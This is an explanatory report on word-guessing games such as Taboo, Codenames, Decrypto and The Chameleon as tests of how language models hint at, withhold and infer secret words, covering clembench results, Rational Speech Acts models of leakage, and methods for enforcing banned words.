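# What word-guessing games show about how language models keep and share secrets

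## The games, the players, and where a model keeps a secret

In a word-guessing game, one player knows a word and another has to guess it. Researchers have had language models play such games since about 2023, partly to test their general conversational skill and partly to study how they hint at something they may not name, how they withhold something they know, and how well they judge what another player has worked out. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

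The *secret* in these games is the word, object or code that one player has and another must guess or must not learn. The *holder* is the player who has the secret, whether or not they give hints, and the *guesser* is the player or model that tries to name it. Some games add an *ally*, who is meant to understand the holder's hint, and an *eavesdropper*, who hears the same hint but should learn nothing from it.

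### The rules

In Taboo, a party game from 1989, the holder draws a card with a word at the top and five related words below it. The holder has to get teammates to say the top word without using it or any of the other five. For example, the holder might have to get them to say "baseball" without using "sport", "game", "pastime", "hitter" or "pitcher". Teammates can guess as often as they like until time runs out, but the team loses a point whenever the holder uses a banned word.

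Twenty Questions is much older; people played it at London dinner parties in the 1780s. The holder thinks of an object, and the guesser asks up to twenty questions, which the holder must answer truthfully with yes or no. The guesser wins by naming the object within those twenty questions.

In Codenames (2015), two teams share a grid of 25 words. One player on each team, the spymaster, has a key that shows which words belong to each team, which are neutral, and which one is the "assassin". A team that picks the assassin loses immediately. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "ocean 3" for *beach*, *whale* and *water*, and the teammates, who have no key, try to pick those words.

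Three more games come up often in this research. In The Chameleon, players who know a word have to show that they know it without giving it away to the one player who doesn't. In Decrypto, a player gives hints meant to help teammates, but not the opponents listening in, work out a three-digit code. In Hangman, the guesser proposes letters and the holder shows where each correct letter falls in the word.

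### How games became tests of chat models

Researchers mostly test chat models by asking a fixed list of questions with known answers, or by letting people talk to two models at once and vote for the better one. Only the second method involves real conversation, but it lacks the control of a fixed list. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* that games offer some of both, because the rules and the secret are fixed but the players still have to talk to each other.

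*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) presented an early working version of the idea and was the starting point for most of the work described below. In its framework, also called clembench, models play short text games, usually with copies of themselves. An ordinary program called the Game Master runs each game. It sends the players their instructions, checks every reply against the rules, passes legal moves to the other player and keeps score. If a player still can't produce a legal reply after some reminders, the Game Master aborts the game.

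In one round of Taboo, Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, played both player A and player B. The Game Master gave A the word "ugly" and banned "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". A began its clue with "Something that is not pleasing to the eye". The Game Master copied the clue into a separate prompt for B, which had not seen the secret word or the banned words, and B guessed "eyesore". The Game Master then told A that the guess was wrong and asked for another clue. Both players were the same model, and only their instructions made A the holder of the secret word. Nobody had to write a reference answer, because success depends only on whether B names the word in time.

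The framework separately measures how many games a model gets through without an abort and how well it plays, then combines the two into a single *clemscore* from 0 to 100. A low score may have little to do with words or secrets, since the Game Master in the 2023 version rejected replies for even slight formatting errors. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that the quality scores typically measure the pair of players together, so they can't separate a good describer from a good guesser. When the two players are copies of one model, a clue may succeed because both copies make the same odd association, which a human partner might not share.

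The first benchmark had 250 game instances, 30 of them Taboo. By July 2025 the collection had grown to 15 text games and six that also use images. Schlangen and colleagues report that human players averaged 86.93 for quality on the original set of games, against 82.23 for OpenAI's o3-mini, then the best model on the leaderboard. That model is now several generations old, so the gap describes models from 2025. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) extends 14 of the games to 30 languages.

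Developers have also begun to train models on the games. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes a training recipe for the LM Playschool Challenge, which tests whether practising dialogue games makes models more capable in general. A model trained on Taboo may score well at it because it has learned that game and little else, so the challenge's final evaluation includes 360 closed episodes from families of games that are new to the models.

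### What a model has to work with

Unlike a person who draws a Taboo card and remembers it, a chat model has no memory of that kind between turns. OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. To continue a conversation, software resends the earlier messages with the new one, and the model works from the whole text.

The text starts with the *prompt*, the instructions that set up the game, which may include information that only this player can see. Next comes the *public transcript*, the part of the conversation that every player can see: the clues, guesses and answers so far. The model also has its *weights*, the billions of numbers that were set in training and stay fixed during play. Any information the model has about what "ugly" means and which words go with it comes from the weights.

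Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, text for their own use, before they answer. Other players don't see it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) wrote in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard the trace between turns, so a model that picks a secret word while reasoning has lost it by the time the first guess arrives. They documented this failure in ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, in Gemini 3 and in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

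This is out of date for newer models, at least for developers. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 models receive both the earlier messages and the earlier reasoning by default, while its previous models receive the messages without the reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those two series keep the reasoning from all previous turns by default, while older ones, including Sonnet 4.5, keep it only for the current turn. Developers can override these defaults, and the consumer apps may not follow them. A finding that a model forgot its word therefore depends on the model's version and on this setting, and a study that doesn't report the setting is hard to interpret.

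A trace that survives is one form of *private state*, meaning information that a model carries from turn to turn and that the other players cannot see. Another is a notepad that only the model can read and edit, and Baldelli and colleagues built several versions of one. Private state is only useful if it contains the secret. Anthropic's newer models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the request, and on a fairly simple one, such as "Let's play Hangman!", they may skip the reasoning, which leaves no trace to keep.

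### Three places a secret can sit

Many studies put the secret in the prompt. In the Llama game, the instruction containing "ugly" stays in player A's text on every turn, so the model doesn't have to remember it. The researchers also know the word, so a program can check whether the model says it. Such studies can measure how well a model hints or how discreet it is, but they can't show whether it could remember a word it chose itself.

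Researchers can also put a secret into the weights. They train a model until it behaves as though it had a particular word to hint at or protect, then run it with a prompt that never mentions the word. Anyone who wants to find the word has to question the model or look for signs of the word in the numbers it computes as it runs.

A model can also play without a secret stored anywhere. Suppose someone asks it to think of a word for Hangman, and it replies that it has one. If no trace containing a word survives, and the model has no other private state, then on the next turn it has only the public transcript, which leaves the word out because the player has to guess it. The model can still answer that there is an A in second position. It can keep giving answers consistent with its earlier ones for many turns, even though no particular word determines them.

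The physicist John Archibald Wheeler described a version of Twenty Questions in which the answerer deliberately picks no object at the start. The answerer only makes sure that each answer is compatible with all the earlier ones, until the questions have narrowed the possibilities to something definite. The questioner can't distinguish this from the ordinary game by the answers alone. The answerer lacks *commitment*, which means having one fixed secret from the start rather than settling on one later. If a model was only asked to think of a word, researchers have to establish that it committed to one before it makes sense to ask how well it keeps the secret.

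### Four tasks that all go by "keeping a secret"

The phrase covers at least four different jobs, and skill at one need not carry over to the others.

In Taboo, the holder avoids certain words while helping the guesser as much as possible. A holder that says a forbidden word such as "ugly" breaks a rule but doesn't betray a secret, because everyone is supposed to learn the answer. A clue too cautious to lead the guesser to the answer is also a failure. Codenames mostly works the same way. The opposing team hears the clue, but if it picks one of the spymaster's words, it only helps the spymaster's side.

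Hinting to an ally while an eavesdropper listens is a different problem, and Decrypto is the clearest example. The ally has to learn a lot from a few words that reveal very little to the eavesdropper, which is only possible if the ally knows something the eavesdropper doesn't. In Decrypto, a team can see its own numbered keywords, but its opponents can't. The player giving hints has to rely on those keywords without making them obvious.

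The rules of Twenty Questions and Hangman require the player holding the secret to reveal it gradually by answering questions about it. A good holder answers truthfully, sticks to one secret and volunteers nothing beyond the answer. A holder that gives a false "no" to protect the secret is cheating.

In the remaining task, a model knows a secret word, must not reveal it, and has to write about something else, such as a short story on a subject it chooses. There is no guesser to help, so anything in the story that helps a reader identify the word is a failure, even if the word itself never appears. Ideally, the story would be just as likely to come from a model that had never seen the word.

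A game's name is a poor guide to which of these jobs a study measures. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 2,000 sessions of people playing against models in three games, one of which is called Taboo. In this version, the human knows a secret word and tries to get the model to say it, while the model tries to work out the word and avoid saying it in the meantime. The model is the guesser, so its wins are evidence that it can infer a word from limited hints in conversation, but hardly any evidence of how it would treat a secret of its own.

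### Theory of mind

Good hints depend on *theory of mind*, or working out what another player knows, believes or will infer. Suppose the spymaster wants the teammates to guess *beach*, *whale* and *water*, but *ship* is also on the table and is the assassin. The clue "ocean 3" looks perfect to someone who can see the key. The teammates, however, see four words that go with "ocean", don't know which three the spymaster means, and may well guess *ship* first. To notice the danger, the spymaster has to imagine seeing the table without the key. The teammates can reason about the spymaster in turn, and ask which of the four words a careful player would have been least likely to mean.

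The first version of clembench included a simpler test of the same ability. A model plays a traveller who gives a travel agent the details of a trip, one by one. Between turns, the Game Master privately asks the traveller whether the agent knows yet where the trip starts or which class the traveller prefers. If the traveller hasn't mentioned a detail, the right answer is no. Random answers would often be right, so Chalamalasetti and colleagues scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

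The traveller's task is closer to record-keeping than the spymaster's, because the answer to every question is already in the transcript, which shows whether the traveller has mentioned the starting point. The spymaster has to predict what people will conclude from a clue they haven't heard yet.

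## How much a hint gives away: theory and a worked example

The Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, is a small mathematical model from cognitive science of the kind of prediction a spymaster has to make. It starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is trying to help, and work backwards from the words to what a helpful speaker must have meant. For any hint, RSA gives the amount an ideal listener's beliefs should change, so it's a useful measure for the games even if no language model does this calculation.

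### Two listeners and a speaker

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) explains the model using three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. Someone says "my friend has glasses", when their only other option was "my friend has a hat". Two of the faces have glasses, but most people pick the one with only glasses, because a speaker whose friend had both could have said "hat" and left no doubt.

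RSA builds up to that inference from a *literal listener*, who knows what the words mean but doesn't think about the speaker at all. Write *w* for a candidate (a face, or a word in a game) and *h* for a hint. The literal listener's belief in *w* after hearing *h* is

L₀(w | h) ∝ fits(h, w) × P(w)

Here fits(h, w) is 1 if the hint *h* is true of the candidate *w* and 0 if it isn't. P(w) is the *prior*, the listener's belief in *w* before the hint. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for every candidate and then scales the results to add up to 1.

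The speaker chooses hints by their effect on this simple listener:

S₁(h | w) ∝ exp(α × U(h, w)), where U(h, w) = log L₀(w | h)

The hint's utility, U, is highest when the literal listener becomes certain of the right candidate. It is minus infinity for a false hint, so the speaker never gives one. The parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favors hints with higher utility. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a speaker with a very large α nearly always gives the hint with the highest utility. When α is close to zero, the speaker picks almost evenly among the true hints.

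Finally, the *pragmatic listener* reasons about that speaker, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

L₁(w | h) ∝ S₁(h | w) × P(w)

In the faces example with α set to 1, a speaker whose friend has both a hat and glasses says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third. A speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4, while a literal listener would give it 1/2.

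Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online, who saw sets of three objects that differed in colour, shape or texture. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, and their bets supplied the prior. A third group was given the actual word, such as "blue", and bet on the object. The prior alone barely predicted the third group's bets. Combining it with the speaker rule gave predictions that correlated with the bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) shows that the speaker rule is the formula above with α = 1, which makes a word that fits two objects half as likely as a word that fits only the right one.

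That is a very close fit, but the task was tiny and the speakers were cooperative. Goodman and Frank note that real speakers often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they doubt the listener will draw the inference. Researchers usually adapt the model by changing U, for example by penalizing long or rare words. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which applies RSA to language models, adds rules to U about what a speaker may properly assert.

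### Adding someone to hide from

A helpful speaker has no reason to hold back. To model Decrypto, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) add a penalty for what the eavesdropper learns. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, they give the speaker this utility:

U(h, w) = β log L₀(w | h) + ε log(1 − E(w | h))

E(w | h) is the eavesdropper's belief in the secret after the hint. The weight β is how much it matters that the ally understands the hint, and ε is how much it matters that the eavesdropper doesn't. Both range from 0 to 1 and can change during a game. On the last turn of Decrypto, a team that hasn't been intercepted yet can be intercepted once without losing, so ε is 0 and the speaker can be as plain as they like.

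With α, β and ε all equal to 1, the speaker picks each hint with probability proportional to L₀ × (1 − E), the chance that the ally is right multiplied by the chance that the eavesdropper is wrong. If the ally and the eavesdropper know the same things and reason in the same way, both have the same probability *p* of finding the secret, and the product is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 1/4, when *p* = 1/2, so the speaker can do no better than a hint that gives each listener an even chance of finding the secret.

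The speaker also has to be right about the eavesdropper. Lupu and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational speaker, whose ally understands every hint, does worse if its estimate of E is wrong. The speaker chooses the hint that looks safest under that estimate, but the hint may be riskier than it looks.

### Guitar, violin, drum and flute

In The Chameleon, the allies already know the word, so a hint only has to convince them that the speaker knows it too. The player who doesn't know the word tries to pass as one of them.

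Suppose the possible words are *guitar*, *violin*, *drum* and *flute*, all equally likely, and the secret is *violin*. The only three hints are "instrument", which fits all four words; "strings", which fits *guitar* and *violin*; and "bow", which fits only *violin*. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the holder picks evenly among the hints that fit, as the RSA speaker does when α approaches zero. A holder with *violin* then gives each hint a third of the time. A holder with *guitar* says "instrument" and "strings" equally often, and a holder with *drum* or *flute* always says "instrument".

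An eavesdropper who hears "strings" can rule out *drum* and *flute*. A guitar holder would have said it with probability 1/2 and a violin holder with probability 1/3, so the eavesdropper's belief in *violin* becomes (1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.40. Hearing "bow" instead would raise it to 1. Hearing "instrument" would lower it from 0.25 to (1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3 + 1 + 1), about 0.12, even though a violin is an instrument, because a holder with *drum* or *flute* has nothing else to say.

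A bluffer, who doesn't have the secret, picks one of the four words at random and hints at it exactly as a real holder of that word would. The bluffer says "strings" with probability 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.21. A real holder says it with probability 0.33, so "strings" is 1.6 times as likely from someone who has the word. This is the *likelihood ratio*, the usual measure of how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the speaker has the word, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

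| Hint | Chance from a holder with *violin* | Chance from a bluffer | Likelihood ratio | Eavesdropper's belief in *violin* | That belief ÷ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "instrument" | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| "strings" | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| "bow" | 0.33 | 0.08 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |

An ally who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker has the word should raise that estimate to 80% after the hint "bow" or to about 62% after "strings", and lower it to 32% after "instrument". Only "bow" is strong evidence, and it also reveals the word to the eavesdropper.

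### Why the evidence equals the leak

The fourth and last columns of the table are the same, as they would be for any other words and hints. The proof is this report's own and uses only Bayes' rule. In it, *s* is the secret and P(h | w) is the chance that a holder of *w* gives the hint *h*.

The bluffer picks a word *w* with probability P(w) and then hints as a player holding *w* would. The chance that the bluffer gives hint *h* is therefore the sum of P(w) × P(h | w) over all the words.

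The eavesdropper, who doesn't know the word either, expects *h* from a real holder with exactly the same probability. Call it P(h). By Bayes' rule, the eavesdropper's belief in the secret after the hint is

P(s | h) = P(h | s) × P(s) ÷ P(h)

Dividing both sides by the prior P(s) gives

P(s | h) ÷ P(s) = P(h | s) ÷ P(h)

The left side is the eavesdropper's new belief divided by the old one. The right side is the ally's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a real holder would give the hint divided by the chance that the bluffer would.

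Against an ideal listener with the same knowledge, a hint is evidence that the speaker has the word only to the extent that it reveals the word. Neither cleverer hints nor a better way of choosing among them changes this. If speakers prefer specific hints, as in Frank and Goodman's version with α = 1, one whose word is "violin" says "bow" more often than "strings". The eavesdropper's belief in "violin" after hearing "strings" then drops from 0.40 to 0.30, but the likelihood ratio also drops, from 1.6 to 1.2.

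A longer list of words helps keep the secret. The eavesdropper's belief can't go above 1, so with four equally likely words the ratio can't go above 4, and a ratio of 4 gives the word away. With sixteen words, a hint with the same ratio leaves the eavesdropper only 25% sure of the word. But in The Chameleon, several players have to give such hints about the same word, and the eavesdropper hears them all. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) proves bounds on how often the players with the word can win.

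A bluffer who speaks late can use what the others have said, and the identity still holds if the belief after the earlier hints replaces the prior. Suppose the previous player said "strings", which leaves guitar at 0.60 and violin at 0.40. An attentive bluffer draws a word with those probabilities and says "bow" with probability 0.40 × 1/3, about 0.13. A real holder's "bow" now has a ratio of only 2.5. Repeating "strings" has a ratio of about 0.77, which is slight evidence that the speaker is bluffing. Karabag and colleagues describe the same dilemma for the chameleon. Repeating an earlier hint can't be wrong but may look suspicious, while a bold guess at the word exposes the chameleon if it's wrong.

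### What breaks the tie

The proof assumes that the ally, the eavesdropper and the bluffer have the same information about which hints go with which words and use it perfectly, but real players often have different information or use it imperfectly.

The most reliable way around this, and the one built into Decrypto, is to use knowledge that only the holder and the ally share. Suppose they once stopped to hear a violinist in a Lisbon railway station. The ally would immediately connect "Lisbon" with *violin*, and a bluffer who wasn't on the trip would hardly ever give that hint. The eavesdropper has no more reason to connect it with *violin* than with *drum*, so their belief stays at 0.25. Lupu and colleagues suggest that a newer model could get a hint past an older one by referring to events after the older model's training data ends, such as a recent news story that linked a politician to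 a plane.

In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) trained two artificial agents from scratch, a speaker and a listener, to communicate about objects without informing an adversary. The pair learned to signal covertly when they had either knowledge that the adversary lacked or extra training time.

But people's private references are often less private than they seem. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues used chats from a game in which players described the same twelve abstract images to each other over six rounds and gradually settled on nicknames for them. Outsiders who read a chat picked the right image 62% of the time, against 8.3% by chance. They did only slightly worse on descriptions from the last round, after the players had had five rounds to develop a shorthand. Those players had no reason to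 hide anything, but Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to disguise their meaning and overhearers could still often work it out. In earlier studies, outsiders also did better when they heard the whole conversation from the start, since an eavesdropper who is present throughout can pick up much of the shared history.

Unequal knowledge can also hurt the ally. Lupu and colleagues give the hint "fusion" for a team whose keywords include *star* and *jazz*. An ally who doesn't know that nuclear fusion powers the stars will choose *jazz*, even if the holder meant *star*.

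A holder can also look for a link that is easy to recognise but hard to think of. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), which introduces a benchmark modelled on The Chameleon, gives the example of "rabbit" as a hint for *hat*. An ally who already has *hat* in mind will soon remember the magician's trick, but an eavesdropper who starts from "rabbit" may never think of hats. For *violin*, the holder could try "Rome", after the story that Nero fiddled while the city burned.

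This only works on an eavesdropper who doesn't search very hard. The ideal listener in the proof tries the hint against every word on the list, so it only has to recognise the link, which is easier than thinking of it. With four words, or even sixteen, a patient eavesdropper can do the same. Given the hint "Rome", it would find little to link it to "guitar", but "violin" would bring Nero to mind. How much "rabbit" leaks in an experiment therefore depends on how thoroughly the model playing the eavesdropper checks the alternatives. The holder can rely on the gap more safely when the list is longer or when there is no list at all.

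The strength of the holder's proof also depends on how the bluffer plays. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, no bluffer is harder to catch, on average over the possible secrets, than one who picks a word at random and hints as a real holder of that word would. Most bluffers are easier to catch. Suppose one plays safe by saying "instrument" nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks evenly between "strings" and "bow". A real holder is now almost seven times as likely as the bluffer to say "strings". The eavesdropper's belief in *violin* is still 0.40, because real holders hint as they did before. The holder's proof has become about four times as strong without giving away any more of the secret, only because this bluffer plays worse.

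This matters for interpreting scores on SNEAK, where an ally sees five decoys and one hint whose writer knew the secret, and has to pick out that hint. Avsian and Heck built the decoys by looking up every word in the category in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and keeping the most common features. These decoys resemble the hints of a bluffer who always says "instrument".

A rough calculation suggests how much difference this can make. Once the benchmark's correction for chance is undone, hints written by people led the eavesdropper to give the secret a probability of about 39%, on lists of ten to twelve words. An ideal eavesdropper would give it about the same probability after a hint that fits two or three of twelve words. If five faithful bluffers had written the decoys in the same style, on average one of the five decoys would also have fitted the secret, and the ally could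 have picked the right hint only about 60% of the time. The language models that played the ally gave the right hint a probability of about 93%. Some of that gap probably comes from the decoys and some from links like "rabbit" that the eavesdropper, also a language model, failed to follow, but the scores alone can't show how much comes from each.

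## Taboo: describing a word without the banned ones

Because the holder in Taboo has nobody to hide from, the best legal clue is the one that gives the secret away most completely.

Schlangen and colleagues present a game in which Llama-3.3-70B had to describe "winter" without saying "cold", "snow" or "season". Its clue was "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures", and the guesser, a copy of the same model, got the word at once. The clue breaks no rule, and a program that searched it for the banned words would find none. But the clue would have failed completely if the model's job had been to keep the word from its readers.

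Suppressing words and concealing a secret therefore need different tests. A program can check for suppression by comparing a text with a list of banned words, but checking for concealment takes a reader who tries to guess the secret. Competitive Taboo, one of the games in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), requires concealment. As in GameArena's Taboo, the holder has to get the other player to say the word before that player works out what it is, so the "winter" clue would probably lose immediately. Researchers have also trained models to conceal a word in a Taboo-like game.

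### Taboo in clembench

For the 2023 benchmark, Chalamalasetti and colleagues picked common, less common and rare English words, and took three banned words for each from a thesaurus. They told the holder not to use the secret word, the banned words or any variant of them. The guesser had three attempts, and the pair scored 100 for a correct first guess, 50 for a correct second, 33 for a correct third and nothing if all three were wrong.

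Because the Game Master also aborted games over formatting errors, such as a missing "CLUE:" label, the number of aborted games doesn't show how often a model failed to suppress a word. The quality score leaves aborted games out altogether. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, got a perfect 100 for quality because it finished only three of 59 games and guessed right first time in all three. (The results cover 59 words, although the paper's list of instances has only 30 for Taboo.)

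Chalamalasetti and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. Their percentages work out to these numbers of games:

| Holder | Guesser | Aborted | Guessed in time | Not guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 3 | 48 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 20 | 37 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 18 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 18 | 30 | 11 |

GPT-3.5 guessed well when GPT-4 gave the clues, naming 37 of the 39 words in the games the pair completed. When GPT-3.5 gave the clues, a GPT-4 guesser did no better than a GPT-3.5 guesser. Chalamalasetti and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was the better describer, and the describer seems to have mattered more than the guesser. The 37 out of 39 probably overstates the pair's performance a little, since their 20 aborted games included nearly half of those with rare words. The two roles may also call for different skills. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues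 (2026) found in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that training a small model on either role lowered its score in the other.

In *clembench2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) added a human score by playing the games themselves. They averaged 80.5 at Taboo, about what a pair would get by guessing six words in ten on the first attempt and the rest on the second. They knew the games well and describe their results as expert play. GPT-4 had scored 76 playing with itself in 2023, but Beyer and colleagues warn that the old and new scores aren't directly comparable, because they used new words and had corrected some of the scoring rules.

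Later leaderboard scores don't help much, because they combine Taboo with other games. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall clemscore of 70 for o3-mini, but that score doesn't show whether the model had caught up with people at Taboo.

### Three ways to enforce a ban

A clemscore also can't show whether keeping the rules makes a model's clues worse. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) measured rule-keeping and clue quality separately in *Don't Say It!*. They copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the board game and had two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write one description of up to 30 words for each card. They ran gpt-oss-20b, which normally writes a reasoning trace first, both with and without the trace. For comparison, the models also described the words with no ban.

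The simplest method was to put the ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues told the model to describe the word so that someone could guess it, without using the banned words or any word with the same root.

Their second method restricts the output as the model writes it. A language model writes in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software can set some of those probabilities to zero, which forces the model to write something else. In one version, before the model wrote anything, the software blocked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a banned word or its root. This was crude because it also blocked ordinary words. On one card, the secret is the exclamation "accipicchia" and the phrase "per la miseria" is banned. Since "per" and "la" are ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the", the software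 blocked 2,171 tokens on that card, including common prepositions and articles. In the other version, the software waited until the model had finished a word. If the word was banned, the software went back to where it began, blocked the token that had started it, and let the model continue.

The third method, which they tried only on Gemma, changes the numbers that the model computes internally. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. To find the feature for a banned word, Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and noted which feature was most active on it. Then, at each step of the description, they changed the activity *h* at one late layer of the model to

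h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d

Here *d* is the average direction of the features for all the banned words on the card, ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activity, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes away from the banned concepts. The prompt didn't mention the ban, so Gemma had to avoid the words without seeing the list.

### How well the models kept the rules

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that avoided the secret word, the banned words, and any word with the same root as a banned word.

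| Model | No ban | Ban in prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Words blocked as written | Activity altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | – |

With no ban, only a quarter to a third of the descriptions would have been legal, so the banned words are ones these models tend to use. When Gemma was asked to avoid them, 91.2% of its descriptions were legal. The reasoning trace helped gpt-oss-20b a lot, presumably because the model could check a draft against the list before it answered. Its 97.4% matches the 97.5% for people who took time over their descriptions. People who answered quickly reached only 82.1%, mostly because they used relatives of the banned words. Altering Gemma's activity worked badly, and 31.4% of the resulting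 descriptions still contained a banned word outright.

Blocking made it almost impossible to use the banned words. But it lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, because the model wrote the secret word itself more often. This happened in 2.1% of descriptions with the ban in the prompt, and in 7.7% or 12.4% with blocking, depending on the kind. Without reasoning, the figure rose from 3.1% to 17.5%. Perhaps the secret word was the best option left once the software had blocked closely related words.

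Candussio and colleagues deliberately left the rule against saying the secret word out of their prompt, to see how often the models would break it anyway, whereas the clembench prompt states it. A person would realise that saying the word defeats the point of the game, so these mistakes do count against the models as describers. But they are poor evidence about whether a model can keep a secret, since nobody had asked these models to keep one.

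### What people could guess

Eight people guessed 30.8% of the words correctly from the models' descriptions. From other people's descriptions, they got 85% when the describer had written carefully and 95% when the describer had spoken spontaneously. Candussio and colleagues think the spontaneous describers could adjust their clues as they went, which the models couldn't, so the 85% is the fairer comparison. People and models also described different cards, but that can't easily explain a gap of more than 50 points. The gap is also much larger than any difference in rule-keeping between people and the models that followed the rules better.

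Candussio and colleagues flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate. Some had nothing to do with the word. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma described a drop of salty liquid such as a tear when the software blocked tokens, and a small hard bump on the skin when the researchers altered the model's activity. Such errors seem as likely to come from gaps in a small model's Italian as from failures at hinting. Other descriptions were close. For "carpenter", gpt-oss-20b described the art of working wood, which fits "carpentry" instead.

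How the ban was enforced also seemed to matter. People guessed 38.1% of the words when the software blocked tokens, but only 23.4% when the ban was in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given the ban in its prompt becomes too cautious and writes something vague, while blocking pushes it towards a less obvious but precise paraphrase. Suppose the word is "winter" and "cold" is banned. Under blocking, the model starts its usual description and has to replace "cold" when it gets there, perhaps with "low temperatures". A model given the ban in its prompt may avoid the weather altogether and write "a period that comes every year". However, Llama-3.3-70B produced "lowest temperatures" with only a prompt, so excessive caution may be a weakness of small models.

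The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. The percentages correspond to about 24 correct guesses out of 63 with blocking and 15 out of 64 with prompting. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Some of the gap may also come from descriptions that contained the answer. Averaged over the models, the secret word appeared in about 10% of blocked descriptions and 2% of prompted ones. If the people in the study saw it at those rates and always recognized it as the answer, that could explain up to half of the difference. However, an experienced Taboo player might rule out any word that appears in the clue.

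When Gemma's activity was altered, 31.0% of guesses were correct, which Candussio and colleagues take as a sign that the method preserves useful associations. But over 40% of its descriptions used banned words, which are usually excellent hints. Nearly half of the descriptions shown to people also drifted into another language, such as English or French.

### Are models weak guessers?

Candussio and colleagues also used Gemma and gpt-oss-20b as guessers, and conclude that models are far worse at guessing than people. Both models guessed from the eight people's descriptions of the same ten cards. Gemma had the right word among its ten most likely guesses 30% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 1.2% of the time, and neither ever ranked it first. The conclusion rests on only ten cards and two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are far more capable, wrote descriptions for the same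 cards but didn't guess.

A bigger problem is how the experiment read a guess. Instead of letting the guesser write an answer, Candussio and colleagues checked whether the first token of the secret word was among the tokens the model computed as most likely to come right after the description. But a chat model may well begin its answer with an article, a quotation mark or a phrase like "The word is", which puts the guess a few tokens later. The method may work especially badly for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI trained it to reason before it answers.

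Two results suggest that something like this happened. First, across all the sets of model-written descriptions and both guessers, the right token came first in only two of about 5,000 cases, although people guessed nearly a third of the words they saw. Even a weak guesser should get the easy ones. Second, gpt-oss-20b wrote 194 descriptions without reasoning while the software blocked tokens, and 17.5% of them contained the secret word. Yet as the guesser, gpt-oss-20b had the word's first token in its top ten for only 2.1% of these descriptions. The measure therefore missed a secret word that was in the text in at least 30 of them.

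A better test would let the guesser reason and then write out a word. In clembench, GPT-3.5 wrote out its guesses and, with up to three attempts, found nearly all the words in the games it completed with GPT-4. Models may still be weak guessers when given other kinds of hints. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found that no model succeeded more than 40% of the time in the board game Concept, while people succeeded more than 90% of the time.

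## Codenames and Concept: choosing and reading hints for a particular partner

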